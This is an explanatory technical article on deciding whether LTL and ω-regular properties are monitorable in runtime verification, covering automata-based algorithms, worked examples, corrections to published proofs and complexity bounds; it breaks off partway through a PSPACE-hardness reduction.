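# Deciding whether an LTL or ω-regular property is monitorable: algorithms and complexity

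## What does it mean for a property to be monitorable, and what exactly is being decided?

Runtime verification means checking a computer system while it runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's behaviour one step at a time and gives a verdict once the steps so far determine whether the system meets a given requirement. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, presents it as a complement to model checking, which examines every behaviour of a model of the system in advance. A monitor does not need a model, so it also works on systems whose internals cannot be inspected.

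Controllers, servers and operating systems are meant to run indefinitely, so engineers state their requirements as properties of infinite runs. A monitor, however, observes only a finite prefix of a run. A prefix that contains a bad state is enough to refute "the system never enters a bad state". But no finite prefix can confirm or refute "every request eventually gets an answer", because a pending request may still be answered and a later one may not be.

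A property is monitorable if every finite sequence of observations has some finite continuation that would permanently settle whether the property holds. An algorithm can test for this before anyone builds a monitor. The time and memory the test needs depend heavily on the notation used to express the property.

### Runs, formulas and automata

Let AP be a finite set of atomic propositions, such as request or answer, that hold or fail at each step of a system. A letter is the set of propositions that hold at one step, and the alphabet Σ = 2^AP contains all such sets. For example, the two propositions request and answer give four letters: ∅, {request}, {answer} and {request, answer}. A finite word over Σ represents what a monitor has seen at some moment, and Σ* is the set of all finite words, including the empty word ε. An infinite word represents a whole run, and Σ^ω is the set of all infinite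 words. A property is a set L ⊆ Σ^ω, also called an ω-language, and a run satisfies the property if it belongs to L.

Engineers usually describe such sets with formulas. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, builds formulas from propositions with ¬ (not), ∨ (or) and two operators about time, X (next) and U (until). For a run w = w₀w₁w₂…, let wⁱ stand for the rest of the run from position i on. The meaning of a formula follows from the meaning of its parts:

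- w satisfies a proposition p if p ∈ w₀.
- w satisfies ¬φ if it does not satisfy φ, and φ ∨ ψ if it satisfies at least one of the two.
- w satisfies Xφ if w¹ satisfies φ.
- w satisfies φ U ψ if some wᵏ satisfies ψ and every wⁱ with i < k satisfies φ.

The connectives ∧ (and) and → (implies) have their usual definitions. Two other common abbreviations are Fφ (eventually φ), which stands for true U φ, and Gφ (always φ), which stands for ¬F¬φ. "Eventually" includes the present step. The order of nested operators matters. GF b means that at every step of the run, b holds then or later, so b holds infinitely often. FG b means that b holds at every step from some point on.

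A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that defines a set of infinite words. Some of its states are initial, some are accepting, and each transition carries a letter. The automaton accepts an infinite word if some path that reads the word from an initial state visits an accepting state infinitely often. It is deterministic (a DBA) if it has one initial state and at most one transition from each state on each letter. In a nondeterministic automaton (an NBA), several paths may read the same word. An ω-language is ω-regular if some NBA accepts exactly the words in it. Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular language.

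A deterministic automaton with two states, "off" and "on", recognizes GF b. It starts in "off", and "on" is the accepting state. From either state, a letter that contains b leads to "on" and any other letter leads to "off", so the automaton visits "on" infinitely often exactly when b occurs infinitely often.

FG b also takes two states, but the automaton must be nondeterministic. Its first state loops on every letter and also has a transition, on letters containing b, to an accepting state whose only transition is a loop on letters containing b. Suppose a DBA accepted exactly the words that satisfy FG b. On the word {b}{b}{b}… it reaches an accepting state after finitely many letters. If we insert one ∅ at that point and continue with {b}'s, the new word still satisfies FG b, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this forever yields a word that the automaton accepts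 although b fails infinitely often. Deterministic automata that cover all ω-regular languages therefore need a richer acceptance condition, such as Muller's, which lists the sets of states that a path may visit infinitely often.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

For a property L, a finite word u is a good prefix if all its infinite continuations satisfy L (uΣ^ω ⊆ L) and a bad prefix if all of them violate L (uΣ^ω ∩ L = ∅). *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits both notions to Kupferman and Vardi. Extending a good or bad prefix never changes its status. A monitor is a deterministic finite-state machine that outputs ⊤ on good prefixes, ⊥ on bad prefixes and ? on all other finite words.

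The output ? covers two very different situations. After some words a verdict may still arrive. After others no finite continuation will ever produce a good or a bad prefix, and such a word is an ugly prefix. As Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, point out, a user who keeps receiving ? cannot see which of the two is the case. Monitorability rules out the hopeless one. A property L is monitorable if

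for every u ∈ Σ* there is a v ∈ Σ* such that uv is a good prefix or a bad prefix of L.

A single ugly prefix is enough to make a property non-monitorable.

Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, traces the first formal definition to Pnueli and Zaks, who in 2006 called a property monitorable with respect to a prefix u if some finite v makes uv a good or bad prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, require this for every u, so their definition depends only on the property. One of Bauer's examples, a ∧ XGF b, shows the difference. It is monitorable with respect to the empty word, since a first letter without a refutes it, but not with respect to the one-letter word {a}. After {a}, the outcome depends only on GF b, and any finite word can be followed by infinitely many b's or by none. The formula is therefore non-monitorable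 under the second definition.

The terms and definitions for monitorability vary between papers. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses "classical monitorability" for the notion that applies to the property as a whole. Grosen and colleagues call this "strong monitorability" and use "weak monitorability" for properties with at least one good or bad prefix. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition: there must be a monitor that detects every violation or one that detects every satisfaction.

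It is stricter because classical monitorability keeps a verdict possible without guaranteeing one. A system that never enters a bad state satisfies G ¬bad, and its monitor will output ? for as long as it runs. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, put this in topological terms. The boundary of L consists of the infinite words that have neither a good nor a bad prefix, which are the runs on which the monitor never reaches a verdict. A monitorable property may have a large boundary, but there cannot be a finite word u whose infinite continuations all lie in it, because such words are exactly the ugly prefixes.

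### The same condition through residuals

The definition quantifies over infinitely many finite words u, which looks unpromising for an algorithm. Many of those words, however, leave the same task behind. The residual of L after u is the set of infinite continuations that satisfy the property once the system has produced u:

L(u) = {w ∈ Σ^ω : uw ∈ L}.

A word u is good exactly when L(u) = Σ^ω and bad exactly when L(u) = ∅. If two words have the same residual, they receive the same verdict after any finite continuation, so it is enough to examine one of them.

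If an NBA with n states accepts L, then L has at most 2ⁿ residuals, because the set of states the automaton can be in after reading u determines which continuations it will accept, and there are only 2ⁿ sets of states. The residuals therefore form a finite graph, with an arrow from L(u) to L(ua) for each letter a. L is monitorable if and only if every node of this graph has a path to Σ^ω or to ∅.

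The graph alone is not enough to recognise L. Diekert and colleagues give the example of the words over {a, b} with infinitely many a's. No finite prefix affects whether a word has infinitely many a's, so the language has only one residual, but a Büchi automaton for it needs two states. The information missing from the graph is not needed to decide monitorability.

Residuals also link monitorability to liveness. A property is live if it has no bad prefix, that is, if every finite word has a continuation that satisfies the property. The residual L(u) is therefore live exactly when no v makes uv a bad prefix of L, and its complement Σ^ω \ L(u) is live exactly when no v makes uv a good prefix. Since u is ugly exactly when both are live, L is non-monitorable if and only if some reachable residual and its complement are both live.

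For ω-regular properties, Diekert and colleagues derive a stronger consequence. If L is monitorable, there is a single finite word w such that xw is good or bad for every finite word x. The proof builds w from the undecided states of a monitor. It starts with a word that leads from the first undecided state to a verdict, then finds the state this word reaches from the next undecided state. If that state is still undecided, the proof appends a word that leads from it to a verdict, and it repeats this step for the remaining undecided states. Verdicts are permanent, so the appended letters do not change those already reached. If the monitor has n states, a word of length at most (n − 1)² suffices.

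### Four formulas by hand

The first example, G ¬bad, is monitorable because it has no ugly prefix. Any finite word in which bad has occurred is a bad prefix, and any other finite word becomes one if the next letter is {bad}. G ¬bad is a safety property, which means that every violating run has a bad prefix. Bollig gives a short argument that all safety properties are monitorable. If a finite word u is not good, some continuation of u violates the property. That violating run has a bad prefix, and every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so a long enough prefix of the run extends u and is bad.

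F done is a co-safety property, meaning that every satisfying run has a good prefix. A finite word in which done has occurred is a good prefix, and adding one letter that contains done makes any other finite word a good prefix. F done is also live, because any finite word can be extended to a run in which done occurs. A live property can therefore be monitorable. The residual test finds no ugly prefix here because the complement of F done, G ¬done, is not live.

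G(request → F answer) has two residuals, depending on whether a request is still unanswered after the finite word read so far. If none is, the residual is the original property. Otherwise, it is F answer ∧ G(request → F answer). Whatever finite word comes next, an endless series of {answer} steps satisfies the property, and an endless series of {request} steps violates it. Both residuals and their complements are therefore live. Every finite word, including the empty word, is an ugly prefix, so a monitor for the property would output ? on every run. If the answer has to come within ten steps, however, a request followed by ten steps without an answer is a bad prefix, and the formula becomes a safety property.

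GF b behaves the same way but has an even simpler structure, since its only residual is itself. Any finite word can continue with infinitely many b's, which satisfies the property, or with ∅ forever, which violates it. Both the property and its complement are therefore live, so GF b is non-monitorable.

Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. One example from Bollig's table is F p ∨ G r. It is monitorable because adding a step with p to any finite word makes it a good prefix. The run in which neither p nor r ever holds violates the property but has no bad prefix, since p could always still occur, so the property is not a safety property. The run in which r alone holds at every step satisfies it but has no good prefix, since r could always still fail, so it is not a co-safety property either.

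### The decision problem

The monitorability problem is to decide, given a description of an ω-regular property L, whether every finite word u has a finite continuation v such that uv is a good or a bad prefix of L. The restriction to ω-regular properties matters because outside this class the condition may hold even though no finite machine can serve as a monitor. Diekert and colleagues give the example of the set of words that begin with aⁿbⁿa for some n.

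Whether a property is monitorable can depend on the alphabet, which is part of the input. Over the alphabet {a, b}, "infinitely many a's" is non-monitorable. If we add a letter c that the property forbids, the same set of words becomes monitorable, because appending c to any finite word produces a bad prefix. Diekert and colleagues call the resulting monitor "in some sense" useless, because it only detects a c and gives no information about whether there are infinitely many a's.

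Whether L is monitorable depends only on L and its alphabet, but the complexity of deciding it depends on how L is described, because the same property can have a short description in one notation and a very long one in another. For example, the formula F(b ∧ Xⁿb), where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X, says that b holds at some step and again exactly n steps later. An NBA with n + 2 states can recognize this property by guessing which b is the right one, counting n steps and checking that b holds again. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it has to record whether b held at each of the last n steps. For any two of these 2ⁿ histories, some continuation satisfies the formula after one but not the other, so the automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states.

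Formulas can be exponentially shorter than nondeterministic automata too. The formula F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ has length proportional to n, but any NBA for it has at least 2ⁿ states. After a finite prefix, the automaton's state must record which of the n propositions have already occurred, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Nondeterminism does not reduce this number, because if accepting runs reached the same state after prefixes with different sets, the automaton would also accept some sequence in which one of the propositions never occurs.

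The complexity of deciding monitorability thus depends on how the property is represented. An algorithm that is fast in the size of a deterministic automaton may be slow in the size of an NBA for the same property, and slower still in the size of a formula.

### How to read the complexity results

Complexity theory measures the time or memory an algorithm needs as a function of the length n of its input. A problem belongs to PSPACE if some algorithm solves it with memory polynomial in n, such as n² bits, and to EXPSPACE if exponential memory, such as 2ⁿ bits, is enough. For n = 50, n² bits is 2,500 bits and 2ⁿ bits is about 140 terabytes. Neither class limits running time directly. A machine with m bits of memory can pass through roughly 2ᵐ configurations before it repeats one, so a PSPACE algorithm may still take exponential time.

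By Savitch's theorem, any problem that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial memory can also be solved deterministically in polynomial memory. PSPACE is also closed under complement, because swapping the yes and no answers of a deterministic algorithm that always halts solves the opposite problem with the same memory. Since L is monitorable exactly when it has no ugly prefix, the questions "is L monitorable?" and "does L have an ugly prefix?" are either both in PSPACE or both outside it, and an algorithm may search for whichever kind of evidence is more convenient.

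Proofs of lower bounds use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of each input for A into an input for B that has the same answer. Any method for solving B then also solves A, so B is at least as hard as A, apart from the time the translation takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. The definitions for EXPSPACE are analogous. To prove that a problem is PSPACE-hard, it is enough to reduce a known PSPACE-hard problem to it. For automata the usual choice is universality, which asks whether an automaton accepts every word over its alphabet. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

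By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved with exponential memory but not with polynomial memory. PSPACE and EXPSPACE are therefore different classes, and no algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem in polynomial space.

Monitorability is harder to decide when the property is described more concisely. Bauer gives a polynomial-time procedure for deterministic Büchi automata. Diekert and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for general Büchi automata. For LTL formulas, they show only that it is PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE, and Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still cite those bounds. Since PSPACE and EXPSPACE are different classes, the bounds cannot both be tight.

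## How is monitorability decided once the property is a deterministic automaton?

A deterministic automaton turns the question into a search of a finite graph. After reading a finite word u, the automaton is in a single state q, and the infinite words it accepts from q form the residual L(u). So u is a good prefix if the automaton accepts every infinite word from q, and a bad prefix if it accepts none. If no path from q leads to a state of either kind, u is ugly. Deciding monitorability therefore only requires checking each reachable state once.

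This works only if the automaton is complete, meaning that every state has a transition on every letter. Otherwise some finite words lead to no state. To complete an automaton, we add a sink, which is a non-accepting state with a loop on every letter, and send all missing transitions there. This doesn't change which words the automaton accepts. The completion has to cover the whole alphabet, including letters that the property forbids, because leaving those out could change the answer, as the previous section's example with the extra letter c shows.

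### The search

Let Q be the set of states, and let Pre*(X) be the set of states from which some path leads into X. Paths of length zero count, so X itself is part of Pre*(X). For a deterministic Büchi automaton (DBA), the procedure has five steps:

1. Complete the automaton and discard the states that no path from the initial state reaches.
2. Find the set E of states from which the automaton accepts no word. A state is outside E exactly when it can reach a cycle that contains an accepting state.
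3. Find the set U of states from which the automaton accepts every word. A state is outside U exactly when it can reach a cycle that contains no accepting state.
4. Search backwards from the marked states to compute Pre*(E ∪ U).
5. If this set contains all remaining states, the property is monitorable. If it misses some state, every word that leads from the initial state to that state is an ugly prefix.

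Step 3 depends on determinism. In a complete deterministic automaton, each infinite word has exactly one run, and the automaton rejects the word if that run eventually stops visiting accepting states. From then on the run moves among finitely many non-accepting states, so it must repeat one, which gives a cycle without accepting states. Conversely, the automaton rejects any word whose run reaches such a cycle and follows it forever. This converse fails in a nondeterministic automaton, because another run on the same word may be accepting.

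Standard algorithms for strongly connected components find both kinds of cycle in one pass over the graph, and the backward search takes another pass, so the total time is proportional to the number of transitions, |Q|·|Σ|.

The formula a ∧ XGF b, which requires a at the first step and infinitely many b's after it, illustrates the procedure. Its DBA adds an initial state "start" and a sink to the two-state automaton for GF b. From "start", letters that contain a lead to "off" and all others lead to the sink. From "off" and "on", letters that contain b lead to "on" and all others lead to "off". Only "on" is accepting.

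The sink is the only state in E. The set U is empty, because the sink accepts nothing and every other state can reach "off" and stay there forever on letters without b. The backward search from the sink finds "start" but not "off" or "on", so the property is non-monitorable. The one-letter word {a} is an ugly prefix because it leads to "off".

A breadth-first version of the backward search also labels each state with the least number of letters that could still produce a verdict, and labels ugly states ∞. Suppose every request needs an answer within ten steps. Before any request, the label is 11, because the shortest violation is one request followed by ten steps without an answer. Three steps after a request that is still unanswered, the label is 7. Grosen and colleagues use a breadth-first search of this kind to compute the tightest such bound for automata with clocks.

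### Bauer's theorem and a gap in its lemma

The polynomial-time result for DBAs is Theorem 5 of Bauer's 2010 paper. It relies on Lemma 5, by which a complete DBA is monitorable if and only if every state has a path either to the sink added by the completion or to a state from which the automaton accepts every word. Depth-first search checks for paths to the sink in time proportional to |Q|·|Σ|.

To find the states that accept every word, Bauer uses a construction that Robert Kurshan published in 1987. It converts a DBA with |Q| states into a Büchi automaton with 2|Q| states for the complement. The DBA accepts every word exactly when the complement automaton accepts none, and checking this takes linear time. The complement automaton consists of two copies of the DBA, with the accepting states removed from the second. A run starts in the first copy, may switch to the second at any step, and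 is accepting if it then stays there forever. An accepting run therefore exists exactly when the DBA has a reachable cycle without accepting states, so this is step 3 of the search in a different form.

Bauer describes the complement automaton as deterministic, but it cannot always be. For example, the complement of GF b is FG ¬b, which no DBA accepts, by the previous section's argument about FG b. The mistake doesn't matter here because the emptiness check works equally well on nondeterministic automata.

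More seriously, the gap in the lemma can make it wrongly classify G ¬bad, a standard safety property, as non-monitorable. Completion adds a sink only for missing transitions, but an automaton may already contain dead states, from which it accepts no word. One DBA for G ¬bad has two states, "fine" and "failed". "Fine" is accepting and loops on letters without bad. All other letters lead from it to "failed", which is non-accepting and loops on every letter. This automaton is already complete, so completion adds nothing. "Failed" accepts no word, and "fine" does not accept every word. Neither state has a path to either of the lemma's targets, so the property fails the lemma's test.

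The second half of the proof is wrong because a continuation can be a bad prefix even when there is no path to the sink. The first half is sound because a path to the sink produces a bad prefix, and a path to an all-accepting state produces a good one. Applying the lemma can therefore misclassify a monitorable property as non-monitorable, but never the reverse.

Lemma 5 becomes correct if all dead states are merged into the sink first, as the search above does with the set E. Bauer removes dead states in an earlier construction in the same paper, and the lemma is correct under that convention. The monitor construction of Diekert and colleagues avoids the problem by starting from deterministic automata in which every state is accepting. A run then fails only when it meets a missing transition, at which point the monitor gives its verdict. Theorem 5 holds despite the gap in the lemma, because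 finding the dead states takes only linear time.

The same merging turns a DBA into a monitor. We merge the states in E into one state with output ⊥ and those in U into one state with output ⊤. All other states output ?. A complete DBA with n states gives a monitor with at most n states. Diekert and colleagues state the same bound for monitorable properties.

### Building a monitor from two nondeterministic automata

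Requirements are rarely given as deterministic Büchi automata (DBAs), and some, such as FG b, have no equivalent DBA. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore construct the monitor from two nondeterministic Büchi automata (NBAs), one for the property and one for its complement.

1. **Automata.** Build an NBA A for L and an NBA B for Σ^ω \ L. If the property is a formula φ, translating φ and ¬φ gives both. If it is an NBA, we have to complement it, which can increase the number of states exponentially.
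2. **Dead states.** In each automaton, remove every state from which it accepts no word.
3. **Subset construction.** For each automaton, track the set of all states it could be in. The tracking starts with the set of initial states. On each letter, a set S moves to the set of all states that some transition on that letter reaches from S.
4. **Product.** Run the two subset constructions side by side, so that a monitor state is a pair (S, T), where S is a set of states of A and T a set of states of B.
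5. **Verdicts.** Output ⊥ if S is empty, ⊤ if T is empty, and ? otherwise.

To see that the verdicts are right, suppose the monitor is in (S, T) after reading u. Any state in S survived step 2, so A accepts some word from it. If S is nonempty, u therefore has a continuation in L and is not a bad prefix. If S is empty, A has no run on u that could still become accepting, so no continuation of u is in L and u is bad. The same argument for B shows that T is empty exactly when u is good. S and T cannot both be empty, because every continuation of u belongs either to L or to its complement.

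Step 2 is needed for the same reason as in Bauer's lemma. If A still had a dead state with a loop on every letter, S could stay non-empty after a violation, and the monitor would then output ? instead of ⊥.

Determinising a Büchi automaton is usually much harder than this. The subset construction records which states the automaton could be in, but not whether any single run keeps returning to accepting states, so the resulting deterministic automaton may not accept the same infinite words. The construction is enough for a monitor, which only has to determine whether some accepting continuation exists. Any state that remains after step 2 guarantees one.

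### The monitor for a ∧ XGF b

For A we can take the DBA from above without its sink, which leaves the states "start", "off" and "on". The complement is ¬a ∨ XFG ¬b, which means that either a fails at the first step or b never holds again from some later point on. An NBA B for the complement has four states. The state "begin" has transitions to "free" on letters without a and to "wait" on letters with a. Both "free" and "wait" loop on every letter, but only "free" is accepting. The state "wait" also has a transition to "quiet" on letters without b. The state "quiet" is accepting, and its only transition is a loop on letters without b. No state in either automaton is dead.

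The product has five reachable states:

| Observed so far | States of A | States of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | {start} | {begin} | ? |
| first letter without a | ∅ | {free} | ⊥ |
| only a first letter with a | {off} | {wait} | ? |
| first letter with a, latest of the later letters with b | {on} | {wait} | ? |
| first letter with a, latest of the later letters without b | {off} | {wait, quiet} | ? |

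If the first letter is ∅, the monitor outputs ⊥ immediately and never changes its verdict. If the system instead produces {a}, {b}, ∅, {b}, the monitor moves to the third row of the table, then the fourth, the fifth and back to the fourth, and it outputs ? after each letter.

No later letter can change this. "Off" and "on" have transitions on every letter, so the set of states of A never becomes empty. "Wait" always remains in the set of states of B. The last three rows lead only to one another. Bauer uses the term ?-trap for a state that outputs ? and has no path to ⊤ or ⊥. A property is non-monitorable exactly when its monitor has a reachable ?-trap. Once the monitor has been built, a graph search finds any such state in time polynomial in the monitor's size.

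Minimising the monitor merges states that give the same output after every finite continuation. The three trapped states output ? after every continuation, so they merge into one, leaving only the initial state, ⊥ and a single ?-trap. In the minimal monitor of any non-monitorable property, all ugly prefixes lead to one state that outputs ? and loops on every letter. Testing for monitorability therefore means checking whether the minimal monitor has such a state.

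### How large the monitor can get

For an NBA with n states, the minimal monitor has at most 2ⁿ states. This is because L has at most 2ⁿ residuals, as the previous section showed, and words with the same residual can share a monitor state. The construction can produce many more states, since complementing the NBA can add one exponential and the subset construction on the complement can add a second, but most of these states are redundant.

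We can also build a monitor of this size without the complement automaton. We run the subset construction on A alone, output ⊥ when S is empty, and output ⊤ when the states in S together accept every infinite word. Bauer uses the test for ⊤ to construct an automaton that accepts exactly the good prefixes. Each set requires a universality test on an NBA, which is PSPACE-complete in general. If A is deterministic, S contains at most one state, and we can test universality in linear time by searching for a cycle without accepting states.

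The exponential bound is nearly tight. The previous section's formula F(b ∧ Xⁿb) has an NBA with n + 2 states, but its monitor needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ histories of length n. If b held at position i in one history but not in another, appending i − 1 copies of ∅ and then {b} turns the first into a good prefix and leaves the second undecided. The monitor therefore has at least 2ⁿ states, which is within a factor of four of the upper bound 2ⁿ⁺². An LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent NBA, and the size of its monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

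A monitor can sometimes be much smaller if it is allowed to miss some verdicts. Diekert and colleagues consider the words over {a, b} that begin with n a's followed by ba and never contain bb. Any DBA for this safety property has more than n states, but a three-state machine can monitor it by reporting a violation when it reads bb. Their definition of a monitor allows this because it requires every verdict to be correct but does not require a verdict on every good or bad prefix. The smaller machine may report violations late. For n = 5, the product construction reports a violation as soon as a run starts with b, but the three-state machine reports nothing until it reads two b's in a row.

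Deciding monitorability may not require building a full monitor. Diekert and colleagues observe that it is enough to have any DBA for the boundary of L, which is the set of infinite words on which the monitor outputs ? forever. Their example is the property "the run begins with w" for a fixed finite word w. Its minimal monitor has |w| + 2 states, because it must compare the run with w letter by letter. But every run eventually gets a verdict, so the boundary is empty and a DBA with one state and no transitions recognizes it. This does not yet give a faster algorithm, because the obvious way to obtain a boundary automaton is to build the product and delete its verdict states, which means building the monitor first.

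### An error in the timed version of the test

The search extends to properties with deadlines. In a timed word, each letter has the time it occurs. A timed automaton has clocks, and its transitions can reset them or compare them with whole numbers. Grosen and colleagues prove that monitorability is decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata and undecidable for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata.

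A state of a timed automaton consists of a location and a value for every clock, so there are infinitely many states. The algorithm represents sets of states by inequalities between clock values, and it can compute both E and Pre* in this form. Determinism again makes U easy to obtain. Complementing a deterministic Muller automaton changes only which sets of locations are accepting, so the complement has the same states, and U is the set of its dead states.

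The version of the paper in the August 2025 proceedings of CONCUR, a conference on concurrency theory, contained a wrong test in its decidability proof. In the notation used here, Grosen and colleagues called a property monitorable if and only if the initial state lies outside

Pre*(Q \ Pre*(E)) ∩ Pre*(Q \ Pre*(U)).

The left-hand set contains the states from which the system can reach a point where ⊥ is no longer possible. The right-hand set does the same for ⊤. A state belongs to both if each verdict can become impossible on some path, even if the two paths lead to different places. An ugly prefix requires more: one and the same state from which neither verdict is possible. In the revised version of 7 October 2025, Grosen and colleagues replace the expression with

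Pre*(Q \ Pre*(E ∪ U)).

The inner set, Q \ Pre*(E ∪ U), is the intersection of Q \ Pre*(E) and Q \ Pre*(U). The proceedings version took the intersection after the outer backward search instead of before it.

The mistake does not depend on clocks, as the property "the first letter is a" over the alphabet {a, b} shows. Its automaton has three states. The letter a leads from "start" to "yes", where the automaton accepts every continuation, and b leads from "start" to "no", where it accepts none. Every non-empty finite word is a good or a bad prefix, so the property is monitorable.

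Here E = {no} and U = {yes}. Only "yes" cannot reach ⊥, and only "no" cannot reach ⊤. The initial state, "start", can reach both "yes" and "no", so the wrong test rejects the property. The corrected test first computes Pre*(E ∪ U), which contains all three states. This leaves no state from which to begin the outer search, so the property passes.

The wrong test rejects every monitorable property that has both a good and a bad prefix, which is a large and useful class. After the good prefix ⊥ is impossible, and after the bad prefix ⊤ is impossible, so the initial state is in both sets. If a monitorable property has bad prefixes but no good ones, as G ¬bad does, every reachable state can still reach ⊥. The left-hand set then contains no reachable state, and the test correctly accepts. The case with only good prefixes, such as F done, is symmetric. The test also correctly rejects every non-monitorable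 property, because an ugly prefix leads to a state where both verdicts are impossible.

One of the rejected properties is the paper's running example, which requires an a within the first 10 time units and no b within the first 20. Either verdict can occur, and the outcome is certain once an event arrives after time 20. The decidability theorem still holds after the correction because the new expression uses the same computable operations. The proceedings version's test was already correct for weak monitorability, which requires only that some verdict still be possible. An earlier preprint by Grosen and colleagues contains the same wrong expression for strong monitorability, so the October revision is the version to use when implementing the test.

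## How is it decided from a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, and why is that PSPACE-complete?

Deciding monitorability takes polynomial time for a deterministic automaton, because every finite word leads to exactly one state. In a nondeterministic Büchi automaton (NBA), runs on the same finite word u can end in different states. Let P be the set of states in which a run on u can end, and let L(q) be the set of infinite words that the automaton accepts from state q. A continuation of u satisfies the property if the automaton accepts it from at least one state in P, so the residual after u is the union of L(q) over all q in P, written L(P).

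So u is bad only if the automaton accepts nothing from any state in P, but it can be good even if no single state in P accepts every word. Testing the states one at a time can therefore give wrong answers both about whether u is bad and about whether it is good.

The first section's two-state automaton for FG b shows one way a state-by-state search can go wrong. FG b has neither good nor bad prefixes, for the same reason as GF b, so it is not monitorable. Call the automaton's initial state, which loops on every letter, "guess" and its accepting state "stay". Completing the automaton adds a transition from "stay" to a sink on every letter without b. Every state then has a path to the sink, so the search would classify FG b as monitorable. But when one run reaches the sink, another run on the same prefix is still in "guess" and can still be accepting.

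To show the opposite error, we add the states "off" and "on" from the automaton for GF b, but make "off" the accepting one. These two states accept the words in which b fails infinitely often. If both "guess" and "off" are initial, the combined automaton accepts every word, because b either fails infinitely often or holds from some point on, so the property is trivially monitorable. But no transition leaves "off" and "on", and each accepts some words but not all, so a state-by-state search would report an ugly prefix.

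### The subset search

To decide monitorability, we search the graph of state sets that the subset construction produces, instead of the graph of individual states. We call a set decided if the automaton accepts either every infinite word from it or none. The property is monitorable if and only if every set reachable from the set I of initial states has a path to a decided set.

For FG b, the reachable sets are {guess} and {guess, stay}. Both have the language FG b, so neither is decided, and the search correctly reports the property as non-monitorable. For the combined automaton, the reachable sets are {guess, off} and {guess, stay, on}. Both accept every word, so the search correctly reports the property as monitorable.

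An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, and a search that marks each visited set needs one bit for every set. For n = 50 that is the 140 terabytes of the first section's example. Diekert and colleagues avoid this by not recording which sets the search has visited. With the details of their sketch filled in, the procedure is:

1. Go through all subsets P of the state set, one after another.
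2. Check whether P is reachable from I. If it is not, go on to the next subset.
3. Guess a path from P, letter by letter, to some set P′.
4. Check whether P′ is decided. If it is not, this attempt fails.
5. After the last subset, answer "monitorable".

Step 3 makes the procedure nondeterministic, so it answers yes if some sequence of guesses succeeds. If every reachable P has a path to a decided set, some sequence of guesses succeeds for every P. Otherwise, every sequence fails when the loop comes to a reachable P with no such path.

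### Why exponentially many sets fit into polynomial memory

The procedure examines the subsets one at a time and reuses the same memory for each, so its memory use depends on how much it needs to handle one subset, however many there are.

| Step | What it stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Loop over the subsets | P, with one bit for each state | n bits |
| Reachability of P | start, midpoint and end sets for each level of a recursion | about 3n² bits |
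| Path from P | current set, step counter and next letter | 2n + log₂\|Σ\| bits |
| Test of P′ | working memory for emptiness and universality | polynomial in n |

The loop treats P as a binary number with n digits and counts from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

A failed guess at a path from I to P doesn't show that P is unreachable, so the procedure can't safely skip P on that basis. The method behind Savitch's theorem correctly determines whether P is reachable. To check whether P is reachable within 2ᵏ steps, it tries every set M as a midpoint and checks whether M is reachable from the start, and P from M, within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. A shortest path never visits a set twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps and n levels of halving are enough. For n = 50, the recursion stores about 7,500 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

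For the path from P, the procedure stores only the current set. The counter ensures that the guessing ends. If P has a path to a decided set, it has one with at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so the procedure can give up after that many steps, and the counter takes n bits.

The last row contains the most demanding test. Emptiness is easy, because the previous section's search for accepting cycles also works for nondeterministic automata. Universality is harder. To test it, we can build an automaton for the complement of L(P′) and check that it accepts nothing, but this automaton may have exponentially many states. Each state still has a short description. In one standard construction, a state consists of a subset of the n original states and, for each original state, a number between 0 and 2n or a blank. For n = 50 this takes about 400 bits. We can generate these states as needed and search for an accepting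 cycle with the same halving method, which then has 400 levels with three descriptions each, or about 480,000 bits (60 kilobytes). Bauer cites a 1985 paper by Sistla, Vardi and Wolper for the result that polynomial memory is enough to compare two Büchi automata, and universality is the special case in which one of them accepts everything.

All four rows are polynomial in the size of the input. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can solve the same problem in polynomial memory, so monitorability for NBAs is in PSPACE. The halving method saves memory but takes more time, because it solves the same subproblems repeatedly instead of storing their answers.

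### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

The lower bound comes from a reduction from the universality problem for nondeterministic automata on finite words. Such an automaton accepts a word if some path reading it from an initial state ends in an accepting state, and it is universal if it accepts every finite word over its alphabet.

Meyer and Stockmeyer showed in the early 1970s that this problem is PSPACE-hard. A run of a machine with m memory cells can be written as a finite word that lists the memory contents after each step. An automaton with a number of states polynomial in m can accept exactly the words that are not successful runs of the machine. It guesses where the error is, remembers a few neighbouring cells, counts about m letters ahead and checks that the corresponding cell has the wrong content. The automaton rejects some word exactly when the machine has a successful run, so an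 algorithm for universality could solve every problem in PSPACE.

Grosen and colleagues give a tidy version of the reduction from universality to monitorability. They state it for automata with clocks, but it works equally well without them. Let N be an automaton on finite words over a non-empty alphabet Σ. We first complete N with a non-accepting sink, so that every finite word has a run. We then build an NBA B over the larger alphabet Σ ∪ {#}, where # is a new letter:

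- B keeps all states and transitions of N, and all of these states are accepting in B.
- B has three new states, r, s and t.
- On #, every state that is accepting in N leads to t, and every other state of N leads to r.
- The state t is accepting and loops on every letter.
- From r and from s, the letter # leads to r and every other letter leads to s. Of these two states, only r is accepting.

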